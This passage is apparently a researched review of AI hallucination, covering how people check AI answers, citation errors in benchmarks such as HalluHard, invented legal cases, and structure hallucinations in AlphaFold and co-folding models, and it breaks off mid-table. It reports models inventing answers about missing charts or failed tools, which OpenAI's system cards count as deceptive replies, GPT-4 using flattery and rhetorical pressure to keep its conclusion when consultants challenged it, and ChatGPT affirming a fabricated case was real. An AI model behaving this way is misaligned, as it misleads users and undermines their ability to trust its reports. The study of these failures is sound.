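A reader can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and still rely on it. In a *Current Opinion in Psychology* review of research on consumers and AI advisers that may hallucinate, O'Laughlin, Blanchard and Garvey argue that researchers often conflate scepticism (recognising that a response is wrong or may need checking), verification (consulting a source) and reliance (using the response in a decision). O'Laughlin's employer, the consultancy Analysis Group (2026), announced the article in October.

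The distinction helps explain the experiments on uncertainty. When Villavicencio and colleagues showed participants a score for each step of the argument, they became less sure of their own answers, yet they did fewer web searches and opened fewer of the links provided. The scores may have made them feel that someone had already checked the argument.

Seeing an AI answer can make people much less likely to check the facts. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people without AI reported doing their own web search for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for those who saw AI answers that expressed no uncertainty. Participants with AI clicked on a linked source for about a third of the questions but said they used the linked sources for about two thirds. One said they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

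#### What checking costs

Suppose a report contains 100 claims, five of them false, and each claim takes three minutes to check. Checking them all takes five hours and finds at most one error per hour on average. If *p* is the share of claims that are false and *c* is the time each check takes, a check that catches every error saves time on average only if an undetected error would waste more than *c*/*p*. Here that is 3/0.05, or 60 minutes. Checking a date in a casual message isn't worth the time, but checking a drug dose is.

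Checks can also be wrong. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants without AI, nearly all of whom searched the web, were right on 65% of the questions that the AI got wrong and 78% of those it got right. A reader who checked the 100 claims with the same accuracy would spend five hours, catch about three of the five false claims, and wrongly reject about 21 of the 95 true ones. The researchers had chosen medical questions that were hard to look up, so an expert with the right reference book should do much better. Still, lay readers who follow the advice to "check everything" would do a lot of work and might still miss some of the errors.

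#### Whether fewer errors mean less checking

If only one of the 100 claims is false, the same five hours of checking can find only one error, so the work is justified only if missing that error would lose the reader more than five hours. Spot checks are also less likely to find an error. A reader who checks ten claims at random will find nothing wrong 58% of the time when five claims are false and 90% of the time when one is, and can then reasonably stop checking.

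A more accurate model could leave more errors in the finished work if checks catch a smaller share of them. If five claims are false and checks catch 90% of the errors, an average of 0.5 errors remain. If one claim is false and checks catch 20%, an average of 0.8 remain. More errors remain whenever the share that checks miss rises by a larger factor than the number of errors falls. Here the missed share rises eightfold, from 10% to 80%, while the number of errors falls fivefold.

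The experiments support this argument only indirectly. Kim and colleagues' participants seldom did their own searches even though half the AI's answers were wrong, so readers may check little even when errors are common. The participants apparently got no feedback on individual answers, and readers cannot respond to errors they do not notice. The actual error rate probably affects checking through what readers notice or have heard about a system. A direct test would vary how often the AI is wrong, keep the style of its answers the same, and count how often readers check. Kim and colleagues kept the share of wrong answers at half, as did Villavicencio and colleagues, so neither experiment can show what happens when errors become rare.

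Readers are more critical when their attention is drawn to the problem. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) had 193 people without professional AI experience try to provoke hallucinations and then rate the output on a scale from −1 to 1. Participants gave it 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for whether they could verify its sources and 0.09 for not being deceptive in how it presented itself. The researchers did not check which statements were true, so the ratings don't show whether participants spotted the errors.

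### Whether professionals do better

Lay readers seldom know enough to correct the model. Professionals often do, but they can still accept its wrong answers. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarises a randomised trial with 758 employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Some worked without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

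Consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster on a product-innovation task that suited the model, and graders rated their work about 32% higher. The other task was a brand-strategy case that required combining a spreadsheet with clues in interview notes. GPT-4 handled the figures but missed a crucial clue. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those given only GPT-4 and 60% of those also given an introduction to prompts.

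Because the consultants were randomly assigned, many in the AI groups could probably have solved the case alone. They had the skill and the evidence, and according to the summary, they erred because they relied too much on GPT-4's analysis. GPT-4 overlooked evidence it had been given, which differs from inventing a fact it never learned, but in both cases the reader gets a polished answer with no sign of what is missing. The trial does not explain why the introduction to prompts made results worse. The researchers also designed the case to be beyond GPT-4's ability, so the drop in accuracy is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work.

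#### When the model argues back

*How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* (Walsh, MIT Sloan School of Management) describes a study by researchers at Harvard, MIT and Warwick of 72 BCG consultants who challenged GPT-4's output while choosing which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives a total of 244 consultants, which presumably includes those who didn't challenge it. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in GPT-4's replies.

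When a consultant first challenged its recommendation, GPT-4 typically responded with more statistics supporting it. If the consultant persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort but kept its conclusion. In response to further questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. Walsh doesn't report how many consultants changed their minds, so "persuasion" here describes the style of the replies more than a measured effect on the consultants.

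Downes, who writes about learning and technology, objects that the study used OpenAI's 2023 model and doubts that the task had a correct answer. The model's age is a serious limitation, because later training may have changed how models respond to a challenge. His doubt about the task is less convincing. The brand-strategy case in the larger trial seems to be the same task or a very similar one, and 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the answer the researchers counted as correct.

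Models can also drop a correct answer when a user objects. Müller and colleagues warn that a model that appears to accept a correction may only be accommodating the user. Whether a model defends or abandons its answer is therefore weak evidence of whether the answer was right.

The consultant study recommends checking facts outside the chat and using separate AI systems to criticise the output. A second model is quick and cheap to use, but it can share the first one's mistakes. Müller and colleagues cite research in which AI assistance helped people verify claims but made them less accurate when the model was convincingly wrong. Asking a chatbot "are you sure?" about Kalai's birthday, or consulting another chatbot, produces more text of uncertain origin, whereas Kalai could settle the question in one message.

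## Information synthesis: missing inputs, false citations and unsupported summaries

Suppose a council officer uploads a report on school start times to a chatbot and asks for a two-page briefing with references. The system can lose information at each stage as it reads the report, searches for other studies, selects the relevant ones, summarises them and cites them. A chart in the report may fail to upload, the search may return only the abstract of a key paper, and the draft may omit a study that found no benefit. The finished briefing may not show these gaps, because the model writes about a document it never received in the same way as one it has read.

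In such a case, the knowledge gap is often in the input rather than the training data. This should make it easier to handle because software can usually detect a missing file or a failed search, but that helps the officer only if the briefing mentions the problem.

### Documents that never arrive

OpenAI tests how models respond to missing inputs by deleting the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. A question might ask for the highest value on a chart that isn't there, and the only correct reply is that the chart is missing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the reasoning model o3 gave deceptive replies to 87% of these questions, and its successor, gpt-5-thinking, to 9%. When the researchers made a web-browsing tool return errors, the rates were 61% and 11%.

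OpenAI calls a reply deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. Meeting this definition doesn't show that the model intended to mislead. If a model makes up what a missing chart shows, its reply also fits the definition of a hallucination.

Training probably accounts for much of the improvement. OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks it could not complete, some with a missing input or a broken tool, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The tests closely resemble that training, so they may overstate how well the training generalizes to other gaps. On AbstentionBench, which covers a wider range of gaps, gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

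Later versions did worse when the image was missing. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2 in December, reports how often two models attempted an answer anyway. Some prompts had strict output requirements, such as a single integer, and others were more lenient.

| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
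| Missing image, lenient format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |

The missing-image rates count every attempted answer, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier 9%. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to GPT-5.2's tendency to follow the format when doing so conflicted with abstaining. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 also attempted more than half of the questions when the format was lenient. A strict format also doesn't force a model to invent an answer, since GPT-5.1 attempted about a third of the questions under either format.

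Between the same two versions, the share of replies in ordinary use that OpenAI's automated monitors flagged as deceptive fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. A model can become more honest on average and still get worse at handling a missing input. The risk is especially high in software that extracts data from documents, because it often requires a fixed format, such as one number per study. Developers can remove the conflict between the required format and an honest answer by allowing an entry such as "not available".

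More recent tests show progress in how models handle failed searches. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models were given a task that would normally require a search but had no search tool available. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the missing tool in its final message ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI gave the rates only in a chart. It ran the test without the standard instructions that its products include to prevent such replies, so users of those products should see them less often.

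#### Correct answers without the document

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the document. The Decoder describes a study in which researchers tested models on image benchmarks without giving them the images. On medical benchmarks, the models kept up to 99% of the accuracy they had with the images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. It outperformed leading models and radiologists on that benchmark.

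The text of a question can evidently reveal much of the answer. A user who tests a chatbot by asking what an uploaded report concludes may get a correct answer that the model inferred from the title. It is safer to ask for a detail found only in the document, such as the number of pupils in the second school it describes, and check the reply against the text.

Users sometimes leave out information that a model needs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that, in health conversations, GPT-5.4 asked for context much less often than GPT-5.2 and was worse at doing so when information might be missing. Yet its score on one version of the health benchmark, which uses criteria that physicians agree on, rose from 94.5% to 96.6%, partly because it was more precise when the user had already supplied enough context. The total score alone does not show that the model had become less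 likely to ask for a missing detail.

### A false reference or an unsupported claim

Once a system starts searching, it can make two kinds of citation error. The officer's briefing might cite a nonexistent paper on school start times, or it might cite a real paper for a result that the paper doesn't report. Searching for the title exposes the first error, but finding the second requires reading the paper.

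*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured both, using 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. After each of the model's first two answers, another language model writes a natural follow-up question, so every conversation has three answers. The prompts for law, research and medicine require the model to support its factual claims with in-text citations.

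The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of those papers have 5 to 30 citations, and half have more than 1,000. The medical questions come from published guidelines, and most of the legal questions come from an earlier test of AI tools for legal research.

#### How the checking works

An automated judge extracts individual claims with their citations and searches the web for each source. It can read full web pages and PDFs, and it stops searching when it has enough evidence or after five rounds. It then decides whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either test.

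In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but wrote that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper says that the answers should not change over time. A reader who checked only the title, authors and year would have missed the error.

Both tests are strict. Under the instructions for legal claims, a reference fails if any detail is wrong, including the year or page number, so a failed reference is not always invented. A claim fails if the source supports only part of it. Fan and colleagues use similar instructions for research and medicine. A model's statement that it needs to check a source does not count as a hallucination.

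To test the judge, two postgraduate students independently checked more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the content decisions, while the students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5% respectively. The sample is small and comes from one field, and the judge's content decisions are noisy enough that differences of a few points between models mean little. The work took the students around ten hours, which suggests a careful reader needs about five minutes per claim.

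#### What search changes

The table shows hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search. For law, research and medicine, the rate is the share of checked claims that failed. For programming, it is the share of answers with at least one invented package, function or installation instruction.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
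|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

Search greatly reduced errors on research and medical questions, but its effect elsewhere was uneven. It made little difference to GPT-5.2 on legal questions, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming questions with search.

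On research questions, search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a failed reference from 38.6% to 7.0%. The share whose content failed fell less sharply, from 83.9% to 29.5%. These two rates overlap, because the judge's instructions also fail the content whenever the reference fails. Subtracting failed references from all hallucinated claims leaves the claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them:

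| Research questions | Reference fails | Real source, unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

Search roughly halved the share of Opus 4.5's claims that cited a real source which didn't support them. It hardly changed that share for GPT-5.2, whose improvement came almost entirely from better references.

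Search therefore makes a quick check of the references less useful. Confirming only that each reference was correct would have caught 46% of Opus 4.5's hallucinated claims without search, but 24% with it. For GPT-5.2 with search, it would have caught only 12%. The remaining errors have working references, which readers may take as a sign that someone has already verified the claim.

#### Why real sources fail to support claims

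A search adds text to the model's prompt, but the basic procedure doesn't limit the answer to the search results. The results may also be incomplete. Fan and colleagues report that models cannot directly open PDF files from the links they retrieve, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. When a model has only the title and abstract, it has a rough description of the paper. If the briefing calls for a detail they omit, such as the size of an effect or the age of the pupils, the model must either report that it could not read the paper or fill in the detail without a source.

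A model working from memory may be more likely to have learned that a paper exists than what it found. Titles recur in reference lists across the web, while the details of a method or result may appear only in the full text.

The choice of sources may explain part of the difference in error rates between the two models. Claude Opus 4.5 cited encyclopaedic sources much more often, while GPT retrieved more research papers. A claim from an encyclopaedia is probably easier to support because the page is open and its facts are plainly stated. If so, Opus 4.5's lower error rate is partly due to its use of easier sources, which a specialist might consider too shallow for a research briefing.

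Models make similar errors in programming. A model may tell a user to install a package that doesn't exist, or it may invent a function for a real package. Invented functions were more common than invented packages. One of the benchmark's examples calls Python's standard JSON reader with a nonexistent option for ignoring comments. A programmer usually discovers the error when the program crashes, but a false statement about a paper doesn't produce an error message.

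#### Obscure sources and invented ones

Fan and colleagues also separately tested models on 350 short questions, some about artworks and papers they had made up and others about real but little-known ones. One question asked for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar. Another asked which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, which doesn't exist. Models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the obscure real ones.

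They suggest that an obscure work leaves enough traces in the training data to prompt a guess, but too few to make the guess accurate. A user who tests a chatbot with an invented title may therefore be reassured when it declines to answer, and then get false details about a real paper that has been cited only six times.

#### Why other tests report far lower rates

OpenAI's December 2025 system card reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing had hallucination rates below 1% in five areas, including legal questions and academic essays. HalluHard reports rates of 35.6% on law and 52.6% on research for the same model. Both results can be right because the tests used different questions and different definitions of an error. OpenAI used prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations and looked for factual errors. HalluHard used specialised questions and prompts that asked for a citation with each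 claim. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the cited source didn't fully support it, even if the claim itself was true.

A true claim with the wrong source does less harm than a false one, but it still misleads a reader who relies on the source. HalluHard's rates are best read as the share of cited claims in difficult subjects that a strict checker would reject, and they probably overstate how much of an ordinary answer is false. The models in the paper all date from August to December 2025, so the rates may also be too high for current models.

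### Errors that carry over

Research conversations rarely end with one answer. The officer might next ask what later start times would cost, and the model's prompt would then include the whole earlier conversation, along with any false statements in it. The snowballing described earlier can therefore continue across several answers.

Hallucination rates in HalluHard rose over successive answers on law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes. As evidence, they counted how many incorrect references from the first answer reappeared later in conversations about research. These models worked without search:

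| Model | Incorrect references in first answer | Repeated later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 (20%) |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 152 | 19 (13%) |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 223 | 21 (9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 (4%) |

At these rates, repetition is unlikely to account for the whole increase. The count leaves out subtler carry-over, such as a cost estimate that assumes a false result from the first answer without citing it again. Another possible cause is that the follow-up questions were harder. The model that wrote them for legal conversations was told to ask specific questions focused on precedents, cases or principles, and more specific questions tend to need rarer facts.

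The programming results are consistent with this alternative. The hallucination rate fell in later answers, and Fan and colleagues attribute this to tasks narrowing from building a whole program to fixing one function. The content of the follow-up questions evidently matters as well as the length of the conversation. An experiment could separate the two causes by asking the same follow-up question after a correct first answer and after a false one.

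More reasoning before each answer gave mixed results. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% at low effort, rose to 33.5% at medium effort and fell to 25.7% at high effort. Opus 4.5's rate stayed near 45% at every level, but it made more checkable claims at high effort (1,454) than at low effort (1,184), so its hallucinated claims rose from about 550 to 650.

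### Summaries that go beyond the source

Models can make errors when summarising a document, even though the facts are already in the prompt. Many products try to supply the facts this way through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the passages, even when the passages are relevant.

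Their work draws on a leaderboard that the company Vectara has run since 2023. The leaderboard uses Vectara's own model to detect hallucinations. As the leading models' scores bunched together, Vectara concluded that its original documents no longer separated the models well and introduced a harder set. A good score on an older summary test may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will handle longer or more technical documents.

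"Unsupported" is again broader than "false". If a summary says that teenagers' body clocks run late but the officer's report never mentions this, the addition is true but unsupported. Fan and colleagues argue that summary tests partly measure how well a model follows the instruction to use only the given text, so they may not cleanly measure its tendency to hallucinate. The objection is reasonable, but the addition still matters because the officer will think it came from the report and may repeat it to the council as one of the report's findings.

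#### Losing the limits of a finding

A summary can also mislead without adding a new fact. Suppose the report says that pupils at three schools scored slightly higher in mathematics over one term when their schools opened an hour later. If a draft shortens this to "Later start times improve pupils' grades," it drops the number of schools, the size of the effect, the subject and the period, and turns a result about some pupils in the past into a general rule. Checking the reference's title and authors would not reveal these changes.

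Human writers make the same mistake. Every summary leaves something out, but this becomes a problem when the missing detail determines how far the council can rely on the result. A reader can check whom the study covered, how long it lasted and whether the summary changed "did" to "does", which turns a past finding into a general claim.

HalluHard's rule on partial support would catch some of these overstatements, but not omissions. If the briefing accurately cites five studies that favour later start times and leaves out two that found no effect, every claim in it could pass. Fan and colleagues judge up to five claims per answer, which keeps models that write long and short answers comparable, but they do not measure what an answer should have contained. A reader has to search separately or already know the field to find such an omission.

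#### Longer summaries

Longer summaries give a model more opportunities for error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that in conversations where users had flagged errors, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per reply.

The arithmetic is simple if errors are independent. When each claim has a probability *e* of being false, a summary with *n* claims contains at least one false claim with probability

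1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

If a briefing makes ten claims and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 40%. If a better model halves the error rate to 2.5% but writes twenty claims, the chance is still about 40%. These figures are only a rough guide, because errors often cluster around one misunderstood source. A short briefing still leaves fewer claims to check, and at about five minutes per claim, ten fewer claims save about 50 minutes.

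### What happens when the errors get out

A false citation does no damage if somebody corrects it in a draft. Court cases offer unusually clear evidence of what can happen when nobody does, because opposing lawyers check each other's citations and judges publish their reasons.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury case in New York, lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was. When the court ordered them to produce the decisions, they submitted more text that ChatGPT had generated. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned whether they existed.

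The ruling also describes the harm. The other side spends time and money exposing the invented cases, the court loses time for other work, and the client may lose arguments based on real precedents. The ruling covers less about how the invented cases would have affected the outcome, because the other side's lawyers could not find them and told the court.

The damage a false reference does in a scientific paper or a consultant's report depends on how much of the argument relies on it. Removing an invented study changes little if four sound studies support the same conclusion, but if it was the only support, the conclusion has no basis, even if it later turns out to be true. These documents don't routinely face an opponent with a reason to look up every source, so a false reference may last longer in them, and later writers may copy it without checking it.

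#### What a count of cases cannot show

A list of court rulings on invented citations shows that the problem occurs, but not how often. It includes only errors that the author missed, someone else noticed, and a judge chose to write about. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, or how many false citations they removed before filing.

The number of reported cases can rise even as invented citations become less common. Suppose 1,000 filings contain an invented citation in one year and courts catch 10% of them, which gives 100 cases. The next year, better models and more careful lawyers halve the number of such filings to 500, but judges have started using software to check citations and catch 40%. The count doubles to 200. The count could also fall because courts stopped writing about a familiar problem.

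Counts also overrepresent the errors that are easiest to prove. A search of a legal database can show that a case doesn't exist. It takes careful reading to show that a real case doesn't support an argument, and lawyers often disagree about what a case means. Better search tools may therefore reduce invented sources more than they reduce unsupported claims. When GPT-5.2 Thinking used search to answer HalluHard's research questions, claims that a real source did not support were about seven times as common as claims with a failed reference.

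## Drug development: convincing structures, invented evidence and laboratory checks

A laboratory test can show that a predicted drug doesn't work, a safeguard that legal briefs lack. But tests take time and money, and developers make some decisions without them. Developers choose a target (usually a protein involved in the disease), study its structure and look for a molecule that binds to it. They also read earlier research, monitor side effects and prepare a file for the regulator. AI can produce a false output at any of these stages.

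When AI predictions determine which drug targets are tested first, overestimates are much easier to catch than underestimates. *Decoding the dark proteome* (2025) looked for targets in *Wuchereria bancrofti*, a parasitic worm that causes lymphatic filariasis. It prioritized enzymes that an AI model, Boltz-2, predicted would bind strongly to inhibitors on the researchers' list. A binding test will expose a prediction that is too high, but an enzyme whose predicted binding is too low gets lower priority and may never be tested.

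### How a structure model invents a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, and most chains fold into a particular shape. Some proteins have stretches, called intrinsically disordered regions, that keep moving and never settle into one shape. A structure model has to output a position for every atom, so it cannot leave these regions blank, even though the right answer is that they have no single structure.

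AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) explains that it uses diffusion, a method also common in image generators. In training, the software adds random noise to the atom positions in a known structure, and the network learns to recover the original positions. The network learns local chemistry, such as the geometry of bonds, from removing a little noise, and the overall shape from removing a lot. To make a prediction, it starts from random positions and removes noise step by step.

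The predicted structure is one sample from a distribution of possible structures. Its local details are sharp even when the network's placement of the atoms is uncertain, so it looks like a finished answer. An average over many possible structures would look wrong.

Abramson and colleagues name hallucination as the biggest problem with AlphaFold 3's diffusion approach, because the model may invent plausible structure in disordered regions. They addressed this mainly through cross-distillation, adding structures predicted by an older model, AlphaFold-Multimer, to the training data. The older model usually predicts long, loose loops in disordered regions, and AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same. The researchers also added a term to the score used to choose among candidate structures (25 by default). It favours structures with more surface exposed to water, because a loose chain exposes more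 surface than a compact fold.

The loops work as a kind of abstention, since they tell a biologist not to expect a stable shape there. AlphaFold 3 learned to draw them by copying examples, much as a chatbot can learn to say "I don't know" from example answers. This training, called cross-distillation, greatly reduced hallucination but did not eliminate it.

#### Scores that come with the structure

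AlphaFold 3 also gives confidence scores for each part of a structure. The main one, pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100 and predicts how well the distances between nearby atoms would match an experimental structure. It is based on a measure called LDDT, which tests whether the error in each distance is within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long.) If two atoms are really 10 ångströms apart and the model puts them 11.5 apart, the error of 1.5 ångströms is within two of the four limits, so that pair scores 50. Users generally treat a pLDDT above 70 as confident and one below 50 as very low.

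A second score, the predicted aligned error, estimates how far out of place one part of the structure would be if another part were lined up correctly. It is useful when a model predicts two sections of a protein well but their arrangement relative to each other is uncertain.

Diffusion training covers only one noise-removal step at a time, so it doesn't produce the complete structures needed to train these scores. The researchers therefore had the model generate full structures during training, in fewer and larger steps than usual, and trained a separate part of the network to predict the errors in those structures.

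Abramson and colleagues report that hallucinated regions usually get very low confidence scores. These scores give users a warning that they don't get with a chatbot's invented date. But users need to check them, because an invented region may lack the ribbon-like appearance that made disorder easy to recognise in AlphaFold 2's predictions.

A model can also confidently predict a shape that a protein takes only under different conditions. Cereblon, a protein that several cancer drugs bind to, is open when it is alone and closes around certain drugs. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases.

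### Measurements in disordered proteins

Gopalan and Narayanan (2025), in *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, compared AlphaFold 3's predictions with DisProt, a database of experimental evidence on disorder. They chose 72 proteins that were more than 75% disordered and generated 15 predictions for each. They counted a residue as ordered if its pLDDT was above 70 and disordered if it was below. By this test, 68% of residues agreed with the database and 22% were hallucinations. The other 10% were confident predictions in regions known to change between disorder and order, which the researchers counted separately.

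The 22% figure is a poor estimate of how often AlphaFold 3 invents structure. It includes residues that are ordered in the database but received low confidence, which is closer to needless abstention than to hallucination. For 45 of the proteins, the database also had no record of whether their disordered regions can fold, so a confident prediction there counted as a hallucination even if the region does fold when it binds a partner. One of the worst-scoring examples, the von Hippel-Lindau tumour suppressor, has a well-known folded structure in complex with other proteins, so AlphaFold 3's prediction may be right for the complex but wrong for the protein alone.

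Gopalan and Narayanan found evidence for this explanation when they added the usual partners of 17 proteins to the input. The new predictions matched the old ones on 89% of residues, which suggests the model had already been predicting the structures as if the partners were present. They also found that changing the random seed made little difference, so rerunning the model would not have exposed the errors.

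AlphaFold 2's confidence score, pLDDT, can fail. In *Fold or flop*, Sarti and Cazals (2026) examined the model's predictions for all human proteins. They counted each residue's neighbours within 10 ångströms, since real folded proteins pack their chains in characteristic ways. Many suspicious predictions contained helices of 100 to 300 residues, often with sharp bends. Each short piece of such a helix looks normal, so standard checks of bond angles did not detect the problem, and pLDDT was often above 70.

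They then built a second score, which rates each residue by comparing its surroundings with plausible and implausible examples. In 15.8% of 23,393 predictions, at least a tenth of the residues scored high on pLDDT but low on the new score. This figure measures how often the two scores disagree. The error rate could not be measured because most of these proteins have no experimental structure. In 273 proteins with experimental evidence of disorder but no known structure, AlphaFold 2 predicted ordered structure for up to 80% of the disordered residues in the worst-affected groups.

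AlphaFold 3's confidence scores seem to be better than AlphaFold 2's at flagging at least one such error. *AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures* (2025) studied proteins made of repeated sequences, which AlphaFold 2 tended to predict as neat coils. AlphaFold 3 predicted even more of these unrealistic coils but with lower confidence, so it was more useful to users who checked the score.

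### Does the model respond to the binding site?

A drug developer usually wants to know where a small molecule, or ligand, sits on a protein. Older docking programs take a known protein structure and search for a position where the ligand fits. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the structure of the protein and ligand together. On a standard test called PoseBusters, AlphaFold 3 put about 80% of ligands within 2 ångströms of their true position, the usual threshold for success.

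In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether co-folding models respond to the forces that hold a ligand in place. They used CDK2, a protein that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP. Positively charged residues in the binding pocket help hold ATP, which has a strong negative charge. The researchers made three sets of changes to the 11 residues in contact with ATP and used four models to predict the resulting structures. They also ran physics-based simulations to estimate how likely ATP was to stay in the altered pocket.

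| Change to the 11 residues | Simulated chance that ATP is bound | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | all four placed ATP correctly or nearly so |
| Replaced with glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | all four kept ATP in much the same position |
| Replaced with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0% | two kept ATP fully in the pocket, and two shifted it |
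| Replaced with residues of opposite character | 0% | all four kept ATP in the original site |

The glycine result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulation suggests that ATP would still bind some of the time. The results for the other two changes can't be explained that way. In several of the predictions, the models put ATP where the new side chains already were, so atoms overlapped.

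The models' training data included CDK2 with ATP, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on another protein, MEK1, with an inhibitor from a structure that none of the models had trained on. Three of the four models again placed the inhibitor in nearly the same position however the researchers altered the pocket. The fourth, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, failed even on the unaltered protein.

The researchers then applied the changes to 285 protein–ligand complexes using only AlphaFold 3. Among predictions with a confidence above 80, it placed 78% of ligands correctly in the intact pockets. After the changes, it still placed 42% to 52% in the original position, so more than half of the correct placements remained even though the binding site that explained them had been destroyed. Confidence scores did little to distinguish the ligands that stayed in place from those that moved.

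The results were more mixed when the team changed the ligand. They added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which removes the hydrogen bonds that hold it in its enzyme. AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the sugar out, while Boltz-1 kept it close to the original site. Chai-1 ejected it after the first methyl group, which Masters and colleagues describe as the expected response. But their own simulation gave that molecule an 81% chance of staying bound, and binding collapsed only after the second group was added. Chai-1 may therefore have been too sensitive to the change rather than better at modelling the physics.

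#### Why the ligand stays put

The input partly explains this. Before predicting, most of these models search databases for related proteins and use them as a guide. Changing 11 residues in a protein of about 300 barely affects the search, so the model gets almost the same set of related proteins, which still suggests that the protein binds ATP.

The models also have no good way to decline the task. Given a protein and a ligand, they always return positions for both and cannot report that the two do not bind. They can place the ligand elsewhere on the surface or lower their confidence. The binding-site test therefore partly measures whether models abstain when they should, and they often did not give the low confidence scores that would have signalled this.

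Single mutations are a more realistic test than a pocket filled with phenylalanine, because tumours and viruses often become resistant to a drug by changing one residue. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) found that AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 had limited accuracy in predicting how much a single mutation deforms a protein, particularly for the mutations that deform it most.

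### What the 2026 tests found

The most thorough test of unfamiliar cases is *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 2,600 protein–ligand systems released after September 2021, when the training data of AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix ended. For each system, they found the training example with the most similar pocket and ligand position. All four models did well when a close match existed and much worse as similarity fell. Even then, the models usually found the right pocket, so the difficulty was in placing an unfamiliar ligand in a fairly familiar site.

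More training data did not solve this. Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 additional structures, so more of the test systems resembled its training data. At the same level of similarity, it did no better than Boltz-1.

Across the four models, 23.4% of predictions put the ligand too close to the protein, and 16% turned part of the molecule into its mirror image. Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1 that uses a physics-based correction to steer atoms away from impossible arrangements, fixed most of these faults but placed no more ligands correctly. The remaining errors are harder to spot, because a misplaced ligand with sound chemistry passes the checks that catch impossible structures.

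#### The favourable case

Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, reached a more encouraging result. While developing antiviral drugs, they had determined hundreds of unpublished structures of molecules bound to Mac1, a coronavirus protein. They used 489 of them to test three co-folding models and a docking program:

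| Method | Ligands within 2 ångströms |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | about 70% |
| Chai-1 | about 70% |
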